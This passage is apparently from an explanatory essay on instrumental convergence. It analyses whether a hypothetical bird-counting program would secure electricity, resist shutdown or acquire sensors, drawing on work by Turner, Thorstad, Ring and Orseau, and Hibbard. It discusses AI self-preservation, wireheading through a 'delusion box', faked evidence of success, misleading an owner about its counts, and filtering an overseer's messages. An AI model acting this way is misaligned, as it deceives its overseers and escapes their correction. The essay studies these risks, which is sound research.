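| Length of survey | Chance of finishing without backup | Chance of finishing with backup | Value the backup adds | Value after paying 40 |
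|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 99.9% | 99.99% | 0.9 | −39.1 |
| 46 hours | 95.5% | 99.5% | 40.4 | 0.4 |
| 100 hours | 90.5% | 99.0% | 85.3 | 45.3 |

In all three rows, the program understands its dependence on electricity equally well and would do better with a free backup. But it should buy the backup only if the survey lasts at least 46 hours, and not if the survey is very long. At 40,000 hours, or about four and a half years, the backup adds only 18, because the survey will almost certainly fail even with it.

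The result also assumes that an outage ruins the survey. If the program regularly saves its work and can resume when the power returns, it might lose only 50 in an outage. Over 100 hours, the backup reduces the expected number of outages from 0.1 to 0.01, and that reduction is now worth only 4.5. The program should therefore save its work and do without the backup. An engineer who wants a program to give less priority to securing electricity could start by reducing what it loses when interrupted.

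### A formal result about resources

Benson-Tilsen and Soares turned Omohundro's argument about acquiring resources into theorems. In their model, the universe consists of separate regions, and the agent can act in each. The resources it sends to a region determine what it can do there, and its actions may use up resources or produce new ones. Its utility is the sum of the values it places on the final states of the regions. It always follows the best plan its resources allow.

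For the bird counter, the regions could be the lake and a meadow beside it, and its utility could depend only on the lake. Benson-Tilsen and Soares use the term "cheap lunch" for a plan that may need resources to start but causes no permanent loss of resources. Their example is making solar panels, which takes electricity that the panels later replace. They estimate that a square metre of land receives around 10 million joules of sunlight a day. A server drawing 100 watts uses 8.6 million joules a day, so panels that convert a fifth of the light would need a little over four square metres of the meadow.

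By the first theorem, if a cheap lunch in the meadow is compatible with an optimal plan for the lake, there is an optimal plan that takes resources from the meadow. The agent might still leave the meadow alone, because another plan could be equally good. By the second theorem, if resources from the meadow make a better result at the lake possible than the agent could achieve without them, every optimal plan uses the meadow. The third theorem extends this to an agent that cares somewhat about the meadow. Suppose the counts are worth 76 without the panels and 80 with them. If the state of the meadow can change the agent's utility by at most 3, the gain of 4 from the panels exceeds any loss from damage to the meadow, and every optimal plan exploits the meadow. If it can change the agent's utility by 5, the theorem doesn't guarantee that the agent will exploit the meadow.

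They also built a toy universe in which every region is a row of ones and zeros. The agent's objective is to have more ones, but the objective may not cover every region. The agent can "burn" a digit, which destroys it and yields a unit of energy, or use a unit of energy to turn a zero into a one. It changes a region whether or not its objective covers it. If the objective doesn't cover the region and there are enough zeros elsewhere, the agent burns every digit in the region, or all but one. If the objective does cover the region, the agent still burns nearly all the zeros that it doesn't turn into ones.

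Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that their theorems follow easily from the definitions. The agent in their model knows exactly what every action will do and finds the best plan without effort. They accept that the results may be of little use in predicting what a real program with limited computing power would discover. Their model can represent the loss of electricity only crudely, for example with a rule that the agent can no longer act once some region enters a certain state.

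The model also allows the agent to get resources by trade, and predicts that it will do so whenever trade brings more than taking things by force. A bird counter with a bank account and a connection to the grid will usually find it cheaper to pay an electricity company than to build on the meadow, so the theorems are compatible with a program that buys its electricity in ordinary conditions.

### Counting objectives

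Alexander Turner and colleagues, in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021), tried to show that a program would avoid being switched off under most objectives, without assuming any particular one. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, sets out their theorems and then criticises what people infer from them. The program in the model moves between a finite number of states and receives a reward that depends on the state. "Power" here means how well placed the program is to collect future reward, averaged over the reward functions it might have. For a state s,

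Power(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V(s) − R(s)]

where V(s) is the total discounted reward that the best policy collects starting from s, R(s) is the reward for being in s now, and γ is the discount factor.

Suppose a program can either switch off for good or stay on and settle into watching the lake or the car park. There are six ways to assign the rewards 1, 2 and 3 to "off", "lake" and "car park". Being off earns the most in two of them, and staying on leads to the best state in the other four. By the formula, staying on has an average power of 2.67 and being off has a power of 2, if we ignore the reward for the moment of choosing. If the program had nine things to do while on, staying on would be best in nine cases out of ten. Turner and colleagues' theorems generalise this. If one choice leads to a copy of every option another choice leads to, plus some extra ones, the first choice offers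 more power and is more often optimal for most ways of shuffling the rewards. Being off counts as a single state that leads nowhere else, so staying on is usually better.

The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow also considers agents with randomly drawn desires in *Instrumental Divergence*, but reaches a more sceptical conclusion. If the program faces a single choice between one outcome in which it is running and one in which it is off, random desires are equally likely to favour either, so it has no better than an even chance of preserving itself. However, Thorstad reports that Gallow does find that agents may tend to keep their options open.

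The two results differ mainly in their assumptions about what happens after the choice. Half of random objectives favour staying on if it leads to one fixed future, and more than half do if it leads to further choices. The bird counter chooses again every day, so its situation is closer to the second case. But nobody would draw its objective at random, so the share of random objectives that favour staying on may be weak evidence about this program.

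Thorstad develops this objection with a thought experiment that replaces the single "off" state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the program can never leave, where it does harmless things such as counting sheep. In the example above, splitting "off" into ten such states would make one of them the best state in ten cases out of twelve. By the same theorem, most reward functions would favour entering Dreamland. If real programs would behave that way, designers could prevent them from resisting shutdown by offering them Dreamland. If they wouldn't, because a sensible program would value all those states about equally, then counting states doesn't show that they would resist an ordinary shutdown either.

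He also doubts that training could easily have produced the programs that shuffled rewards describe. If someone would help an old woman across the street and would never rob her, swapping the values they place on those two acts gives a robber. It doesn't follow that this person was lucky not to become one. Upbringing and learning made the swapped values unlikely, and training might do the same for a program.

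Thorstad's objection succeeds against the counting argument, but the bird counter's reason to stay on doesn't depend on counting states. Its server produces the bird counts, and its objective gives every state in which it produces no count the same low value. Splitting "off" into ten states therefore doesn't make being off more valuable. Turner and colleagues' theorems would matter more if we knew nothing about a program's objective, but then we also couldn't tell how likely each objective is.

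### From "would help" to "would do"

Thorstad also separates two claims that people often conflate when discussing instrumental convergence. The first is that certain things, such as resources, would help agents achieve a wide range of goals, and the second is that many intelligent agents would actually pursue those things. The second claim is harder to support because agents have several goals. Thorstad says that money would help him with many of his own goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

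He supports this with a small test in which he asked the language model GPT-4o to suppose it was a superintelligent computer with the sole aim of curing cancer as quickly as possible. It proposed sensible strategies, and when he asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up the research, it refused and gave moral reasons. This shows that a model can recognise considerations that its stated goal leaves out. The test is weak evidence of how a model would behave, because GPT-4o only had to describe what it would do and had nothing to lose by giving the decent answer.

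Benson-Tilsen and Soares could accept most of Thorstad's point, since their third theorem already allows for an agent that cares about the region it might exploit. They disagree with him about how strong that concern will be compared with the gain from exploiting the region. Thorstad expects capable programs trained on a lot of human writing to acquire enough concern to outweigh that gain, whereas Benson-Tilsen and Soares expect a powerful agent's goals to leave out much of what people value unless designers take great care.

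Thorstad mainly disputes the claim that agents would pursue influence so far that humanity permanently lost control of its future. He argues that Turner and colleagues' results about shutdown don't establish this claim. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that programs with very long horizons would accumulate resources at the expense of other agents. It is easier to argue that a program would secure electricity, because paying an electricity bill costs little and harms nobody, so a program with a normal share of other concerns has little reason to refrain. If ordinary ways of securing electricity would help the program, it would therefore probably use them, but this inference becomes weaker as the methods become more harmful.

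Thorstad mentions but doesn't pursue a more basic doubt about whether it makes sense to model artificial agents as having goals and optimising for them. A program that mostly follows habits from its training might know that it needs electricity but never act on that knowledge.

### Goals with a limit

Giving the program a goal it can finish, such as counting tonight's birds once, doesn't guarantee that it will limit its effort. In the backup example, a one-hour task didn't justify spending 40 only because the objective counted the 40 as a cost. If the objective is solely to maximise the chance of completing tonight's count, and the program has no other use for money, it should spend the 40 to raise that chance from 99.9 to 99.99 percent. It should then spend whatever remains on the next improvement. To limit effort, the objective also has to penalise spending money, using electricity or disturbing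 other people.

Another proposal is to have the program stop looking for improvements once it finds a plan that is good enough. The economist Herbert Simon suggested this in 1956 and called it satisficing. If the bird counter accepts any plan with at least a 99 percent chance of success, it can stop at the plan without the backup. Benson-Tilsen and Soares think approaches of this kind are promising, but point out that building a second, powerful agent to carry out the task would also pass the threshold, and the rule doesn't make the program prefer the modest plan. Which plan it chooses could therefore depend heavily on the order in which it considers them.

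Omohundro expects programs to have an incentive to get around built-in limits on resource use. As with other constraints, this is plausible if the limit is a separate rule, but not if it is part of the objective, such as a penalty for using extra electricity that outweighs the gain from better counts.

### Electricity that other people already supply

Many programs may never need to secure their own electricity, because data centres already have generators and staff to maintain them. Suppose the server in the backup example already has the lower risk of 0.01 percent an hour, and another 40 would cut this to 0.001 percent. Over 100 hours the improvement is worth only 9, which is less than 40, so the program should leave its electricity to the data centre. An observer would see no self-protection and might wrongly conclude that the program had no reason for it.

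With a reliable supply, the second backup becomes worth buying only once the survey lasts 456 hours (19 days), about ten times longer than with the original supply. A program with a long horizon would still benefit from a better supply, and it would have a stronger reason to act if the data centre cut its maintenance budget.

The data centre's record also covers only accidents, so it doesn't show how likely the owner is to switch the bird counter off on purpose, whether because the budget has run out or because another program counts better. A battery doesn't protect against that risk. The program could reduce it by counting more accurately, charging the owner less, or misleading the owner about how good its counts are.

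## Whether it would want more senses

A program that doesn't value perception for its own sake can still have a reason to acquire sensors, because better information usually leads to better choices. Decision theorists measure this benefit as the value of information, which is how much better an agent expects to do if it can observe something before it acts.

Choosing between dawn and noon without knowing about fog, the bird counter photographs at dawn and expects 0.76 of a perfect count. Suppose it could buy a sensor that detects, without error, whether fog is forming over the lake before dawn. It would wait until noon on the 30 percent of days with fog and photograph at dawn on the others, which gives 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 1.0 = 0.91. The sensor therefore adds 0.15 of a perfect count a day. With the discount factor γ at 0.99, this is worth about 15 perfect counts from tomorrow onwards. With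 γ at 0.5 it is worth only 0.15, so a program with a short horizon might refuse a sensor that a program with a long horizon would readily buy.

### Sensors that make mistakes

Real sensors are sometimes wrong, and a program can acquire more than one. Suppose another program decides each week whether to irrigate a field. Irrigating is worth 60 whatever the weather. Not irrigating is worth 100 if it rains and nothing if the week is dry. The chance of a dry week is 30 percent, so not irrigating is worth 70 on average, and the program chooses not to irrigate.

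The program then gets a weather sensor whose forecast is right 90 percent of the time, in dry and rainy weeks alike. Bayes' rule gives the chance of rain after each forecast:

| Forecast | Probability of this forecast | Chance of rain after it | Best action | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.34 | 21% | Irrigate | 60 |
| Rain | 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.66 | 95% | Don't irrigate | 95.5 |

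The sensor raises the average payoff from 70 to 0.34 × 60 + 0.66 × 95.5 = 83.4, so it is worth 13.4. A perfect sensor would raise the payoff to 0.3 × 60 + 0.7 × 100 = 88, so no weather sensor could be worth more than 18 to this program.

Another sensor of the same kind, with independent errors, adds only 0.9. It changes the decision only in the 9 percent of weeks when the original sensor forecasts dry weather and the new one forecasts rain. In those weeks the forecasts cancel out, the chance of rain returns to 70 percent, and the program gains 10 by leaving the pump off.

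A third sensor adds 2.4, more than the 0.9 the second added, because it breaks the tie in the 18 percent of weeks when the first two disagree. If each sensor cost 1.5, a program that considered one purchase at a time would stop after the first, even though two more would together cost 3 and add 3.3.

If the chance of a dry week is only 2 percent, even the first sensor is worth nothing, though its forecasts are as accurate as before. After a dry forecast the chance of rain is still 84 percent, so the program leaves the pump off whatever the sensor reads. For this program, the sensor has value only when the chance of a dry week is between about 7 and 86 percent.

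The bird counter has more use for extra sensors, because almost any new information about the birds can slightly change the number it publishes. If each camera's estimate is typically off by 8 birds and the errors are independent, the average of 4 cameras is typically off by 4 birds, and the average of 16 cameras by 2. Halving the error takes four times as many cameras, so at some point the gain in accuracy is too small to justify adding another.

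### Good's theorem

Adding a sensor never lowered the irrigation program's expected payoff. The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that the same is true of any free observation an agent makes before choosing, if the agent maximises expected utility. Torsell (2024) points out in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* that Frank Ramsey had anticipated the result in an unpublished note, and that Janina Hosiasson had published an early version of the argument in 1931.

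Schwarz gives a short version of the proof in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*. Let P(E) be the probability of each possible result E of the observation, and EU(A | E) the expected utility of act A given that result.

- Choosing now = max over A of Σ P(E) × EU(A | E)
- Observing, then choosing = Σ P(E) × (max over A of EU(A | E))

An agent that observes before acting can pick a different act for each possible result, whereas an agent that chooses now has to pick one act for all of them. The observing agent can still pick the same act every time, so observing can't have a lower expected value. Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, compare this to a government that may set a different tax system in each state. It can do at least as well as one that must use a single system nationwide, because it can always set the same system everywhere.

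The proof holds only if making the observation uses no money, time or other resources, causes no missed opportunities, and does not affect anything that the payoffs depend on. The agent must also maximise expected utility, update by conditionalisation (its new probabilities are its old ones conditional on what it has learned), and know in advance that it will do both.

The first condition matters most for a program deciding whether to buy hardware. A camera costs money and uses electricity, and its pictures take processor time to analyse. Good's theorem therefore gives the bird counter a reason to use free readings it already receives, but it doesn't show that the program should buy anything. To decide whether to buy, the program has to compare the value of the information with the price.

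Observing can also change the payoffs. A drone would give the bird counter excellent pictures but might frighten the ducks off the lake. Schwarz gives an example, adapted from the philosophers Seamus Bradley and Katie Steele, of a reader who would enjoy a crime novel more than a biography and can learn in advance who the villain is. The information is free, but it would spoil the novel.

A program that updates badly can do worse with a free sensor than without one. Suppose the irrigation program treats its sensor's forecasts as certain, and the chance of a dry week is 2 percent. It will irrigate after every dry forecast, and its average payoff will fall from 98 to about 95. A self-modifying program that detected this fault could correct its updating rule. If it couldn't, it would do better to ignore the sensor.

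Some counterexamples involve other agents who can predict the program's behavior. In one of Schwarz's cases, a psychologist predicts which of two boxes you would take and puts a dollar in that one. Someone who watched her then hands you a note naming the box with the dollar, and you are 90 percent confident that the note is right. You can expect to get the full dollar if you ignore the note, but only 90 cents if you read it, because you will then follow it. Schwarz derives this result from causal decision theory, which evaluates an act by what it would cause. Such cases may matter more for programs, since a program whose code other people can read may be easier to predict than a person.

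Ahmed and Salow describe a subtler failure, in which the observer can't tell exactly what it has observed. In their example, a clock has a single hand that can point in 60 unmarked directions, numbered 0 to 59, and a glance fixes the hand's position only to within one step on either side. You can bet on an odd number or an even number, and each bet costs 60 cents and pays a dollar if it wins. Before looking, you give each bet a 50 percent chance and buy neither. If the hand points at 53, a glance leaves 52, 53 and 54 as possibilities. Two of these are even, so you bet on even and lose. Wherever the hand points, you buy the losing bet after looking.

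You would escape the trap if you knew that your evidence was exactly "52, 53 or 54", because only a hand at 53 produces it. Ahmed and Salow assume that a person who glances at the clock doesn't know exactly what their evidence is. A program with a digital camera is usually better able to tell, because the camera produces a definite file that the program can store and inspect.

Good's theorem also assumes that the agent assigns exact probabilities. Bradley and Steele, in *Can free evidence be bad?*, show that it doesn't hold for agents with imprecise beliefs or desires under the plausible existing rules for how such agents should decide. A program that could only put the chance of fog between 20 and 60 percent might therefore have no guarantee that free evidence is worth having.

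### Making perception a final goal

A designer can also give a program a final goal that involves perceiving or learning. AI researchers call this intrinsic motivation and often use it to make programs explore places where ordinary rewards are rare. Whether such a program would try to acquire a particular sensor depends on the rule its designer uses.

A curiosity reward pays the program for observations it didn't expect. Jürgen Schmidhuber developed early versions in the 1990s. In the simplest rule, the reward is 1 if the latest observation differs from the program's prediction and 0 if it matches. Other rules pay more for larger errors. A more careful rule pays for learning progress:

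Reward = earlier prediction error − present prediction error

Under any of these rules, a program might want a smell detector because it couldn't yet predict what the detector would register. Under the learning-progress rule, it would lose interest once its predictions stopped improving.

Empowerment, which Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed in 2005, measures how much a program can affect what its own sensors will later register:

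Empowerment = max over p(a) of I(A; S)

A is the program's next few actions, S is the sensor reading that follows them, and p(a) is the probability that the program chooses the actions a. I(A; S) is the mutual information between A and S, which is the number of bits one can learn about the actions from the reading. If the actions fully determine the reading, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different readings the program can produce.

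Suppose a program can turn its camera in four directions, each with a different view. Its empowerment is log₂ 4, or 2 bits. Adding a loudspeaker that it can switch on or off doesn't increase this if it can't detect the sound. With a microphone as well, it can produce eight combinations of view and sound, and its empowerment rises to 3 bits, so it has a reason to buy the microphone. It has no such reason to buy a smell detector, because nothing it does changes the smells around it. It also has a reason to secure electricity, because when it is off, it can't affect any reading and its empowerment is zero.

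A knowledge-seeking agent has the final goal of learning which of the possible worlds it is in. Orseau (2011), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents*, proposed it as a fully autonomous alternative to AIXI, which depends on a teacher to define its task through rewards. The original rule was

u(h) = −ρ(h)

where h is the history of everything the agent has done and observed, and ρ(h) is the total prior probability of the worlds that fit this history. Utility rises as the agent rules out more worlds. Suppose it starts with eight equally likely worlds. If its camera rules out four of them, ρ(h) falls from 1 to 0.5. If a smell detector can then rule out two of the remaining four, ρ(h) falls to 0.25. The agent would want the detector for this reason, even though the smells make no difference to any bird count.

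These rules can give a program a reason to acquire senses that serve no outside task, which the value of information alone can't do. But they reward different things, so none of them amounts to a general desire for richer perception. A program whose final goal was to maximise some measure of its sensory input would need another rule, and it might satisfy that rule without acquiring new sensors.

### The delusion box

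The program can edit the software that the bird counter's pictures pass through, so it could replace the pictures with any others without changing its utility function. Ring and Orseau (2011) studied this possibility in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* by giving several ideal agents a delusion box, a device that lets an agent replace its own observations.

All their agents are variants of AIXI and choose actions with the same equations:

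- v(ha) = Σ ρ(o | ha) × v(hao)
- v(h) = w × u(h) + max over a of v(ha)

The agent takes the action a with the highest value v(ha). To find this value, it considers every observation o that might follow the action and weights each by its probability ρ(o | ha). The value of the resulting history is the utility at that step, multiplied by a horizon weight w, plus the value of the best action after it. The calculation continues in this way into the future. The agents differ only in u and w:

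| Agent | Utility u | Horizon weight w |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | The latest reward, between 0 and 1 | 1 for a fixed number of steps, then 0 |
| Goal-seeking | 1 when its observations show that it has reached the goal, which can happen only once; otherwise 0 | Halves with each step |
| Prediction-seeking | 1 if it predicted the latest observation correctly; otherwise 0 | 1 for a fixed number of steps, then 0 |
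| Knowledge-seeking | −ρ(h) | 1 at one fixed step in the future, 0 at all others |

The delusion box lies between the environment and the agent. When the environment produces an observation oᵉ, the agent receives o = d(oᵉ). The agent can choose the function d as part of each action. Initially, d leaves every observation unchanged.

The reward is part of what the reward-seeking agent observes, so the agent can program the box to give it a reward of 1 at every step. It doesn't know at first that the box exists. Let P be the probability it gives to the box existing, and r̄ the average reward it expects if the box exists and it doesn't use it. Ring and Orseau compare the lowest value that using the box could have with the highest value that not using it could have:

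- Using the box is worth at least P × 1.
- Not using it is worth at most P × r̄ + (1 − P) × 1.

These bounds favour leaving the box alone. They assume that an agent which tries to use a box that doesn't exist gets nothing, and that an agent which leaves it alone in a world without one gets the maximum reward. Using the box is still better when P > P × r̄ + 1 − P. Moving the terms with P to one side gives P × (2 − r̄) > 1, so the agent will use the box at the latest when

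P > 1 / (2 − r̄)

A reward-seeking bird counter that earned a reward of 0.76 a day would use the box by the time it was 81 percent sure the box existed. One that earned 0.2 a day would use it by the time it was 56 percent sure. By exploring, an agent can become almost certain that the box exists, so any agent with an average reward below 1 will eventually use it.

This result applies to a program whose final goal is the reward signal. Training a program with rewards doesn't necessarily give it that goal, as the key-collecting program described by Salib shows. A program that had learned to value keys would have no reason to use a box that displayed a high reward but no keys. Whether a trained program would use a delusion box therefore depends on what it learned to pursue.

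The goal-seeking agent judges its success entirely by its observations, so it can use the box to fake evidence that it has reached its goal. For example, a bird counter with the goal of seeing a flamingo might show itself a picture of one. Faking the evidence is better if it is faster than doing the work. Each step of delay halves the value of success, so if the agent needs one step to fake success and five to achieve it, using the box is better once P exceeds 2^(1−5), or about 6 percent.

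The prediction-seeking agent can program the box to produce a sequence that it finds easy to predict. It would make more mistakes predicting the real environment, which is more complicated. It would therefore have a reason to replace all its cameras with a blank screen, the opposite of what someone hoping to encourage curiosity would want.

Ring and Orseau compare the reward-seeking agent's use of the box to human drug use, but note that the agent can still reason and receive other information from the world. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents must replace that information with their own signals, so they blind themselves.

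The knowledge-seeking agent gains little from the box because it wrote the program that produces the false observations, so it learns nothing new about the outside world from them. In a 2013 MIRI interview, *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*, Orseau said that knowledge might be the only non-trivial goal that an agent can't fake by manipulating its environment, though he wasn't completely sure. The agent may still try the box to learn how it works. Ring and Orseau claim only that it won't use the box consistently.

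They present their results as "statements" supported by "arguments", and give proofs only where they can. Their statement about the knowledge-seeking agent covers a version that already knows what each action will lead to, and they only expect a version that has to learn this to behave similarly. The argument about rewards is the easiest to check because it depends only on the two bounds above.

### When the environment can change the agent's code

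At first, nothing can harm the agents in Ring and Orseau's model, so they have nothing to lose by using the box. Ring and Orseau then let the environment read and rewrite each agent's code. They assume that an infinitely fast device outside the environment runs whatever code is stored inside it, so an agent can "die" by losing the code that pursues its goal, but not by losing power.

For comparison, they define a survival agent, whose only final goal is to keep its original code intact. Its utility is 1 at each step where its code is the original and 0 otherwise. This agent has a reason to explore as far as it safely can, because understanding dangers helps it avoid them. But it may stop exploring too soon. Suppose the environment deletes the agent's code for one step whenever it takes a certain action, and then restores it. Once the agent has learned this, it will never take that action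 again, so it won't find out if the environment later becomes harmless.

Ring and Orseau then argue that a reward-seeking agent with a delusion box would behave like the survival agent. Their argument covers a special case with two simplifying assumptions. First, the environment can replace the agent's code only with a "simpleton" that always takes the same action and sets the box to show a reward of 0. Second, the box can falsify the reward while still passing on all other information from the environment, so the agent doesn't have to give up that information to get false rewards.

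As long as its original code is running, the best reward-seeking agent sets the box to 1 and receives the maximum reward of 1. If the simpleton replaces it, the reward is 0. The survival agent also receives a utility of 1 exactly when its code is intact. The two agents have the same horizon, so the same actions are best for both. Ring and Orseau think the conclusion holds more generally, but they don't prove it.

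If they are right, a reward-seeking bird counter with a delusion box would lose its reason to buy a second camera for the reeds, because its reward would no longer depend on the birds. It would still have a reason to buy sensors that helped it protect its code, such as a camera on the server room door. It would probably secure its electricity too, since the box can't deliver reward to a program that isn't running. An observer who saw it buying cameras could easily think it was still trying to count birds.

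The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have a harder choice, because using the box cuts them off from information about threats. Ring and Orseau suggest that a goal-seeking agent might first look for a safe state and use the box once it is safe. It could make itself safe by hiding, removing threats or negotiating. It might prefer the box if pursuing the real goal was dangerous.

The knowledge-seeking agent also has a reason to protect its code, because a simpleton can't choose informative actions. But keeping its code intact isn't enough to satisfy it. Ring and Orseau consider a related agent that receives a utility of 1 whenever an observation surprises it. If that agent stays intact but never sees anything surprising, it gets no utility, so its goal differs from the survival agent's. The knowledge-seeking agent might therefore risk exploring somewhere new when the survival agent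 would stay put.

Ring and Orseau conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best design for an artificial general intelligence. Their reason, that such an agent doesn't deceive itself, is weak support for that conclusion. A knowledge-seeking program at the lake would have no reason to publish a count each evening, and it might drain the lake to find out what was at the bottom.

### Noise that looks like information

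In the interview with MIRI, Orseau explained that the original knowledge-seeking agent works only in deterministic worlds, where the same actions always lead to the same observations. If there is randomness, the agent may treat noise as information and "stare at a detuned TV screen forever". He accepted that one could call this self-delusion too.

Aslanides, Leike and Hutter (2017), in *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, explain the flaw by separating two reasons why an agent may be unable to predict an observation e. The agent's overall probability for e is

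ξ(e) = Σ w_ν × ν(e)

where ν(e) is the probability of e according to hypothesis ν, and w_ν is the agent's confidence in that hypothesis. The agent may be uncertain about which hypothesis is true, and it can learn its way out of this. Or the true hypothesis may itself make e random, in which case further watching won't help.

Both −ξ and −log ξ reward an agent for improbable observations, whichever reason made them improbable. Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, corrected the flaw with an agent that values the information it gains:

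Information gain = Ent(w before the observation) − Ent(w after it)

The entropy Ent(w) = −Σ w_ν × log₂ w_ν measures how undecided the agent is between its hypotheses, where w_ν is its confidence in hypothesis ν.

Suppose a program thinks there is a 50% chance that coots are nesting in the reeds, and one look would settle it. It could instead watch a screen of 100 pixels, each of which turns black or white at random in every frame. It already knows that the screen is random.

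| Observation | Surprise, −log₂ ξ | Information gain |
|---|---|---|
| First look into the reeds | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Second look into the reeds | 0 | 0 |
| Each frame on the screen | 100 bits | 0 |

A program that seeks surprise (−log ξ) would watch the screen forever, while one that seeks information would look into the reeds once and then explore elsewhere. Curiosity rewards based on prediction error would also keep a program watching the screen. The learning-progress rule avoids this because it rewards improvement in predictions, and the program's predictions of the screen never improve.

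Aslanides's thesis, *AIXIjs* (2017), used a small simulated grid to compare two agents that sought improbable observations with one that sought information gain. He placed a tile that produced random observations next to their starting position. The first two agents stopped exploring and watched the tile, while the third explored the grid normally. He built the grid to trap the surprise-seeking agents, so the result doesn't show how often an ordinary environment would trap them. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, note that surprise-seeking and information-seeking agents both learn to behave optimally in the long run if their world is deterministic and a computer could simulate it.

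Orseau and colleagues show that the information-seeking agent also avoids traps it could never escape. A careless definition of knowledge could make such traps attractive. Orseau pointed out in the interview that an agent trying to predict all future observations might jump into a trap where it would observe the same thing whatever it did. A program with that goal could succeed by destroying its cameras. If its goal is information gain instead, the program has a reason to keep its cameras and to add any sensor that could help it decide between hypotheses.

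### Judging the world instead of the observations

Most designers want a program to do something other than learn, so they need a way to prevent self-delusion that also works for goals such as counting birds. Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, proposed calculating utility from the program's model of the world instead of directly from its observations. He cares about his dogs, for example, and when he can't see them, he judges how happy they are from his belief that they are resting in the kitchen. Watching a film doesn't change his view of the real world, because he knows the film is fiction.

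In his proposal, the program first uses its history h of actions and observations to learn a model q of its environment. It then calculates

u(h) = Σ P(z | h, q) × u_q(h, z)

Here z is a possible history of the hidden states of the world, P(z | h, q) is the probability the program assigns to it, and u_q is the utility if z is true. The program's own actions are part of h. If the bird counter feeds itself a picture of 100 ducks, its model includes the fact that it made the picture, so its estimate of the number of ducks on the lake doesn't rise. The picture also hides the real lake, which makes the next count less accurate.

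In one of Hibbard's two small examples, a variable in the environment keeps the same value for four steps and then takes a new value at random. The program scores 1 each time it correctly predicts the next value. If it observes the variable, it can predict three out of four values correctly and has an even chance on the other, for an average of (3 + 0.5) / 4 = 0.875. If it uses a "delusion box" to replace its observations with ones it has chosen, it can only guess, and averages 0.5. Real observations therefore add 0.375 per step, so the program does not use the delusion box.

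The other example shows that the program also has to keep using its sensors when they can't detect the thing it cares about. The environment has three variables that change in a regular pattern, with a 1 percent chance of an irregular change at each step. The program sees two of the variables and has to match the third. If it worked out the pattern and then covered its sensors, it could predict the hidden variable for a while, but the irregular changes would gradually make its predictions useless.

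Hibbard acknowledges that two examples don't prove that every program of this kind avoids self-delusion. The designer also has to describe what matters before the program has learned its model, and the program must then find something in the model that fits the description. "Birds on the lake" might match decoys as well as ducks, or nothing. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2015), Hibbard kept the proposal but expected future systems to learn models too complex for people to understand, which would make a mismatch harder for designers to notice.

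Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, reach a similar result. An agent has no incentive to deceive itself if its utility function depends only on the real state of the world and not on how the agent has distorted its observations, but it has a strong incentive to do so if the function scores the observed reward. They also describe a remaining problem, which is that an agent still learning what its utility function should be might distort the evidence so that it seems to support a function that is easier to satisfy. For example, if the bird counter is supposed to work out what to count from the warden's messages, it might filter out every message in which the warden asks it to count more than swans.

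Hibbard suggests that model-based utility may motivate agents to increase their ability to observe the world, just as it motivates the agents in his examples to preserve that ability. But he points out that an agent in a deterministic world gains nothing from further observation once it has learned an accurate model. In such a world, a program that counts birds could eventually calculate every count without a camera. At a real lake, where birds come and go unpredictably, it would have a lasting reason to keep its camera clean and to buy another whenever the better counts were worth the price.

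## Machines built to recharge themselves or to grow sensors

Decades before anyone studied ideal agents such as AIXI, engineers had built machines that recharged their own batteries, and one inventor had grown a device that responded to sound without having designed an ear for it. None of these machines had a description of itself, so a machine does not need one to secure electricity or gain a new sense.

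### Machines that find a charger

The neurophysiologist W. Grey Walter built robotic "tortoises" in Bristol in the late 1940s and described them in a 1950 article, *An Imitation of Life*. Each had a light sensor, a shell that closed a contact when it bumped into something, two motors, and an amplifier with two vacuum tubes. One motor drove the front wheel, and the other steered it, turning the light sensor along with the wheel.

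In the dark, the steering motor kept turning, so the tortoise wandered in loops while its sensor swept the room. A moderate light stopped the steering motor, and the tortoise headed towards the light. A very bright light started the motor again, and the tortoise veered away.

Walter put a bright lamp and a battery charger in a hutch. A tortoise with a full battery approached the lamp from across the room but turned away at the entrance, where the light was too strong. As the battery ran down, the amplifier became less sensitive, so the lamp no longer produced a signal strong enough to turn the tortoise away. It drove in and touched the charging contacts. Once the battery was full, the lamp repelled it again and it left.

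The tortoise's circuit contained nothing that represented a battery or a charger. Walter had recognised the need for electricity and placed the charger where a tortoise with a weak amplifier would end up. If he had removed the charger and left the lamp on, the tortoise would still have driven into the hutch. A low battery would not have led it to a charger in a dark corner.

Bird and Di Paolo, in *Gordon Pask and His Maverick Machines*, use the tortoises to warn about interpreting behaviour. A few basic mechanisms in a complex environment gave the illusion that the tortoises made decisions and sustained themselves. They cite Valentino Braitenberg's "law of downhill synthesis and uphill analysis", under which it is fairly easy to build things that look complex and are hard to understand. An observer who knew only that a tortoise went home when its battery was low could easily conclude that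 it had a self-model.

The Johns Hopkins Beast, which engineers at the university's Applied Physics Laboratory built in the early 1960s, wandered the laboratory's corridors and plugged itself into ordinary wall sockets to recharge. Dozens of transistors wired into logic and timing circuits controlled it, without a computer. In the first version, an arm with switches followed the wall until the switches detected a socket, and the machine then pushed out two prongs. A later version used ultrasound to steer along the corridor and light sensors to find the black sockets against the white walls.

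The Beast could use sockets that nobody had installed for it, but its engineers had still built in the need for electricity. Its circuits extended the prongs in response to a certain pattern of touch or contrast, which a dead socket would also have produced. To recognise its need for electricity, the Beast would have had to represent what the socket was for. It could then, for instance, have tried a floor with a separate supply after failing to charge on another.

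### Reward for reducing a deficit

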